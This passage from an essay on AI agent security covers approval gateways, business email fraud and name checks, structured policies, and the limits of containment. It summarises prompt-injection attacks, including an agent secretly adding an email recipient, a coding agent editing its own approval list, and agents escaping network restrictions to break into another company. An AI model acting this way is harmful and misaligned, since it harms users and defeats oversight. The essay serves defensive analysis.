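4. The gateway carries out only the stored action, so the agent can't substitute another.

European rules for online payments similarly require that an approval code be valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw.

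In one test, the user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a second recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the request when they saw only the agent's description, and all refused it when the gateway's card listed both recipients. Across all tests, the card raised the share of attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results show that the card contains the necessary information but don't show whether a busy user would read it.

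A hijacked agent could also send repeated requests until the user gives in. In simulations with a modelled human approver, this flooding succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even though this design's gateway limits how often an agent may ask. An accurate card shows only the action, so it would not reveal that a refund request falsely claims approval.

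## Attacks that no fixed rule can stop

False claims of approval also work on people. In business email compromise, a criminal breaks into or imitates the email account of a supplier, lawyer or executive and asks for a payment. An employee believes the message and pays through the company's usual system. The bank receives a valid instruction from someone authorized to give it, so a security key or a signed payment would only confirm that the employee meant to send the money.

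The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Victims reported losses of $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost more. True losses are probably higher because many victims never report the fraud.

### Call-backs and second approvals

No record shows whether an emailed invoice is honest, so companies can't automate the whole decision. They can turn parts of it into facts that a person or a program can check:

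| Partial fix | The fact it checks | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back rule | Someone at the phone number already on file confirmed the new bank details | Whether that person had the authority to change them |
| Two-person approval | Two different authorised people approved the payment | Whether the invoice is genuine |
| Name check by the bank | The account belongs to someone with the name the payer typed | Whether the company owes that person money |

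A call-back rule works only if the employee calls the number on file. The payment system can hold the money until somebody records a call, but a hurried employee may call the number in the fraudster's email or record a call that never happened.

Two-person approval helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently missed one false invoice in five, both would miss only one in 25. But the second approver usually sees the same invoice, already signed by the first, and may trust that signature instead of checking.

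Published measurements of either rule are scarce, but the FBI describes a case in which a similar query between banks saved the money. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million after an email that seemed to come from the company handling the purchase. The FBI got the receiving bank to freeze the account. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank asked the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions, which turned out to be false, and the city's bank recalled the payment. The receiving bank asked because an earlier victim had reported the account, so a payment to a new account would not have prompted the query.

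### Matching names to account numbers

Banks traditionally routed transfers by account number and ignored the name, so a fraudster could send a supplier's invoice with a different account number and the payment would go through. In 2020, the UK's six largest banking groups introduced a check called Confirmation of Payee. Before the first payment to a new recipient, the payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name matches the account, then tells the payer if the result is a match, a close match or no match.

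The results were mixed. Strategy&'s *IBAN-name check* (2023), written with the Austrian and German central banks and the Euro Banking Association, reports that in the first quarter after the check began, the value of the frauds it could prevent fell by more than 10% at banks that had it and rose by more than 60% at banks that didn't. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) explains that criminals were moving to receiving accounts at firms that could not yet answer a name check. These frauds kept rising overall at the six banking groups throughout 2020. The regulator believes they would have risen more without the check, but this is hard to establish because the pandemic had increased scams of every kind.

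The Netherlands had a similar experience. According to a European Parliament document quoted by Strategy&, fraudulent domestic transfers fell by 81% after Dutch banks introduced a name check, but the banks reported a massive increase in fraudulent transfers to accounts elsewhere in Europe. Finextra's *Rabobank and Friss unlock the value of Iban-Name Check for insurers* gives the Dutch bank Rabobank's own figure of a 70% fall in invoice fraud.

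The check warns the payer when the name doesn't match the account, but the payer can still send the money. According to Strategy&, more than a quarter of the relevant UK fraud attempts succeeded despite a "no match" warning. The real share may be lower, because customers rarely report the scams they abandon. Some fraudsters coached their victims to expect the warning, for example by saying that a "safe" account was too new to produce a match. Others gave the victim the real name of an accomplice whose account would pass the check. The Payment Systems Regulator's follow-up, also titled *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), found that payments to scammers after a "no match" were becoming less common.

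Blocking these payments instead of warning about them would stop many legitimate ones, because honest mismatches are very common. *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, from the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL, reports that 60% of early checks in Luxembourg gave a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while banks could not complete the other 7%. Strategy& cites an official count that put fraud at only about 0.0012% of EU credit transfers in late 2020. If that rate still held and every fraud produced a "no match", fewer than one such warning in 10,000 would involve fraud, and customers who learned to ignore the warning would usually be right.

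Name checks have since become nearly universal in Europe, so criminals have fewer accounts that the checks can't verify. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that the checks cover over 99% of payments on the UK's main instant transfer system. Banks across the EU have had to offer the check since October 2025. In a survey described in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, half of the people who had noticed the check said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer, though that figure includes typing mistakes as well as fraud.

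Changing who bears the loss also helps. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many victims of these scams. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation for the UK regulator, found that losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The rule gives banks a reason to look harder at suspicious payments, but it doesn't give them a conclusive way to tell whether a payment is honest.

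### Treating the model as untrusted

Companies trust their employees to make payments and then try to catch the mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should not trust a language model in this way. An operating system restricts each program from outside because any program could be hostile. The paper proposes treating the model the same way, whether the danger comes from an attacker, an error or the model's own goals. Training models to resist attacks still helps, but security must not depend on it.

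The paper supports this with eleven attacks on real agents. In several of them, the designers had overlooked a fairly simple rule:

- **Amp**, a coding agent, could edit the settings file that listed which commands it could run without approval. An injection got it to add the attacker's commands. The designers could have made the file read-only for the agent.
- **DeepSeek's chatbot** decoded a script hidden in an uploaded file, and the user's browser ran it. The script stole the token that kept the user logged in. Ordinary protection against cross-site scripting would have stopped this.
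- **Devin**, another coding agent, had a tool for making a test server public. A malicious website got it to publish its entire file system. A limit set outside the agent could have restricted what the tool exposed.

The paper classifies all eleven attacks as failures to control where information goes, and at least six as failures of least privilege. It predicts that the right controls would eliminate a large fraction of attacks. Eleven chosen examples can't establish the size of that fraction, and ten of them come from one researcher, J. Rehberger, whose blog, Embrace the Red, is listed among the paper's affiliations. The paper acknowledges that some tasks still require decisions that its controls can't yet make.

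### Tasks that require following instructions

Suppose Ana asks her coding agent to install a program by following the setup guide on the program's website. The guide has steps for downloading a package, changing a setting and running a script. An attacker who can edit the guide adds a command that sends Ana's secret keys to a stranger.

The software around the agent can establish that this command came from the website and not from Ana, but every legitimate step came from the website too. Refusal by default is the condition that fails, because Ana couldn't use the guide if the system refused all instructions from untrusted text.

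*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents often need new instructions partway through a task, so the mechanism that prompt injection exploits is not malicious in itself.

Two of the eleven attacks show how closely a malicious instruction can resemble a legitimate one. Cursor, an AI code editor, leaked secrets after reading a malicious ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system. The attack worked only if the developer had switched off approval prompts. Programmers use tickets to assign work, so an agent that ignored them would be useless. In AI ClickFix, a web page got an agent to click a button that secretly copied a command, then open the command line and paste it. Many genuine setup guides also include commands to copy and paste.

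*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests defending against AI ClickFix by requiring the user's consent before the agent copies anything from the browser to the command line. It concedes that the user must then decide which instructions are appropriate. Ana asked for the installation and doesn't know what the script does, so she would probably approve the copy.

A digital signature on the guide would let the software check that the guide came from the program's publisher and that nobody had altered it since. A policy might then allow the agent to do more with a signed guide than with a forum post. But according to the paper, a signature establishes the guide's origin, not its safety. The publisher may have made a mistake, or an attacker may have taken over the publisher's account.

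Ana can still limit the damage a bad instruction does. If the agent follows the guide in a sandbox that contains no secret keys and can reach only the sites the package needs, there is nothing for the added command to steal. The sandbox doesn't help if the program itself is malicious, because Ana will eventually want to use it with her own files.

### False information without instructions

An attacker can also mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a hotel near a conference, and a rival hotel has posted reviews falsely claiming that the best one has bedbugs. The agent books a different hotel. Or suppose she asks for a summary of a supplier's report that lists sales growth as 40% when it was 4%, and the agent accurately copies the false figure.

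Perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent either mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that false data can corrupt the details of an agent's actions even when the agent follows no outside instructions. The refund email that falsely claimed a department head's approval worked this way.

These attacks give software no fact to check. It can record which account posted a review and when, but an honest guest and a liar can leave identical records. There may also be no harmful request to block. An agent that summarises the supplier's report only displays text, and Ana makes the bad decision herself. CaMeL does not prevent this either.

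The system can, however, restrict which sources the agent uses for important details. It can take a price from the shop's checkout page instead of a review, or a sales figure from audited accounts instead of a supplier's email. It can also display the source beside each figure, so Ana knows what to verify. Comparing several sources helps if they are independent, but fifty reviews by one competitor are a single source.

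Limiting what an agent can do reduces the cost of the remaining mistakes. It could choose refundable bookings, or pay small bills automatically and leave large ones to a person. Software outside the model could also apply the banks' name check more strictly than people do, by refusing to pay any new account without a full match and sending those cases to Ana. At Luxembourg's rates, she would see about 40% of payments to new accounts, so this is practical only if the agent mostly pays accounts that someone has already confirmed.

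### Rules that depend on meaning

An agent can't follow a rule such as "share nothing sensitive" without judgment, because whether information is sensitive depends on who receives it and what else is shared with it. Ana's home address belongs on a delivery form but not in a public review, and an employee's salary can go to the payroll department but not to a supplier. Two harmless facts, such as a patient's home town and a rare diagnosis, can also become sensitive when combined.

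*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that words like "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express. This rule also lacks a fact that software can check. Even with the salary, the recipient and the whole message available, the software may still need to interpret them.

A company can use a narrower rule instead. If it labels the payroll folder as confidential, information-flow control can stop anything in that folder from leaving the company. But the rule will also block the payroll office's phone number if it is stored there, and it will miss a salary that someone typed into an ordinary email. The rule also leaves part of the judgment to whoever assigns the labels.

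A second model can make the judgment instead. Copty and colleagues consider actions that show no sign of an attack and stay within the agent's permissions, but don't fit the purpose a company deployed the agent for. They tested whether their profiles of agents' purposes, described earlier, helped a model classify requests as legitimate, outside the agent's role, abusive or malicious, using their benchmark of 887 examples across 35 agents.

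With only an agent's ordinary configuration and no profile, the model had an average F1 score of 45%. (F1 combines the share of a class that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right.) The profile raised this to 79%. The largest gain was on requests outside the agent's role, which the model could hardly recognise without the profile. Its score on these rose from 8% to 76%.

They also tested whether a model could detect misbehaviour in more than 10,000 completed AgentDojo runs. Given one run that went wrong and one that didn't, the model rated the bad one as more suspicious 94.9% of the time when it had the profile, and 89.7% of the time when it had only the agent's configuration. The profile helps, but the model is still making a judgment, and an attacker can look for cases it gets wrong.

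### Turning a request into a policy

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent enforce their policies exactly, but somebody first has to work out which policy the user wants. Users state their wishes in ordinary language, so many systems have a language model translate them into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that existing systems typically use the translation without validating it. If the translation is wrong, the software will enforce a rule the user didn't intend.

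The paper sets out what a correct translation would require. Let *N* be what the user wrote and *P* the formal policy. The two must agree in every situation *s* that the agent could reach and for every action *a*:

*P* allows *a* in *s* ⇔ *N* allows *a* in *s*

A program can work out the left side but can't reliably work out the right side, because *N* is ordinary language. Suppose Ana writes, "Send the draft to the team, but nothing confidential." Her words don't specify whether the team includes a contractor who joined yesterday, or whether an unannounced launch date is confidential. Another model could compare *P* with *N*, but its answer would also be a probabilistic judgment. If a perfectly reliable interpreter of *N* existed, the software could use it directly and would have little need for *P*.

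The paper divides the problem into three parts. Grounding means defining the terms the policy relies on, such as which people belong to the team. Checkability means restricting how users write requests, or which rules the policy may contain, so that the two can be compared more reliably. Synthesis means building a translator with a known limit on how far *P* can differ from *N*, and updating *P* as the task changes. All three remain open problems.

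It is also hard to choose how detailed a policy should be. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, policies about individual clicks and keystrokes break easily, while broad policies may have nothing concrete to enforce. A model that infers the policy from the agent's whole conversation would have more evidence of what Ana meant, but an injection could influence the model, as with Progent's rule updates.

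Narrower checks are possible. Progent's solver can prove that an updated policy allows nothing new, but not that the original policy was right. Ana can read a short policy herself. Developers can also test a translator on examples. If it makes no mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, its error rate on similar cases is probably below 0.3%, but that estimate doesn't apply to cases chosen by an attacker.

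### Whether models could judge well enough

People also make mistakes when they approve payments, and companies accept the occasional loss. The best models now resist nearly all the prompt injections in some tests. Models might therefore become reliable enough that outside controls are no longer worth using.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two reasons not to rely on the model alone. Instructions are ambiguous, so even a well-behaved model may misunderstand what the user authorised. Models are also fragile, since their behaviour can vary between runs or change when an attacker rewords the input. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but researchers have built attacks that beat both at once by optimising a separate part of the attack against each.

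How much this matters depends on how much money is at stake. If an agent wrongly approves one false request in a thousand, the expected loss is 10 cents on each false $100 refund claim and $6,000 on each false $6 million invoice. A shop might reasonably accept the first risk and still want a fixed limit that rules out the second.

Fixed limits can fail too. In a talk, Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included everything the agent needed (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). He still recommended limiting what a compromised agent can do and monitoring it continuously.

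The objection is strongest for the tasks in this section. An outside rule can cap Ana's hotel budget, but the agent still has to decide which reviews to believe. A model with better judgment would be less likely to believe the wrong ones, a risk the cap can't reduce. So the case for outside controls is no reason to stop improving models.

### Replacing prose with structured data

A company could stop accepting invoices as free text instead of teaching an agent to read them safely. Suppliers could submit each invoice as a form with an order number, an amount and an account number. Ordinary software could then check the form against the purchase order, the delivery record and the bank details on file. An instruction hidden in an email would have no effect, because no model would read the email. This may work better than any agent for routine purchases.

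The form doesn't guarantee that its contents are true. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's account can submit a request to change the bank details, with a valid number in the right field. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, so the company can't refuse every such request and again has to phone the supplier to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends rejecting any input that breaks explicit format rules, but warns that valid input can still contain malicious instructions. For example, a field for delivery notes could hold a complete prompt injection.

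Many tasks require an agent to read prose. A form can record that a customer gave a hotel two stars, but Ana wants to know why. She also can't require every website to publish its setup guide in a format that her agent can verify. Structured data works best where one organisation, or a group of regular partners, controls both ends of the exchange. This is much more common between a company and its suppliers than on the open web.

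### Agents that look for a way out

Another objection is that an agent that is capable enough will find flaws in whatever system confines it. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, agents used a shared service to get around their network restrictions and broke into another company's systems.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that this containment failed because it did not follow the paper's principles. The checks did not cover every route out, and the agents, which were supposed to run in isolation, could leave data for one another in the shared service. The paper concludes from the incident that containment needs to be more complete, not that it is impossible.

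The paper adds that explicit policies have advantages over relying on a model to behave well. People can understand why a rule blocked an action, and tools can check the rules and the enforcing software against a specification. Developers can also tighten a policy without accidentally permitting something new. Retraining a model doesn't give them that assurance, because the new version may resist one attack better and another worse.

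This reply makes the paper's position hard to refute, since one can attribute almost any escape to an incomplete check. The paper's logical guarantee also assumes that the enforcing software works correctly, and a capable agent may attack that software. The paper concedes that reliable containment is difficult to build in practice, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

It recommends keeping the trusted part of the system small and single-purpose, so there is less to get wrong. A program that only checks payment requests is much easier to inspect than a service that downloads software from the internet, but an agent that needs those downloads can't do its work through the payment checker. Even a flawless checker would pass a false invoice that met all its rules.
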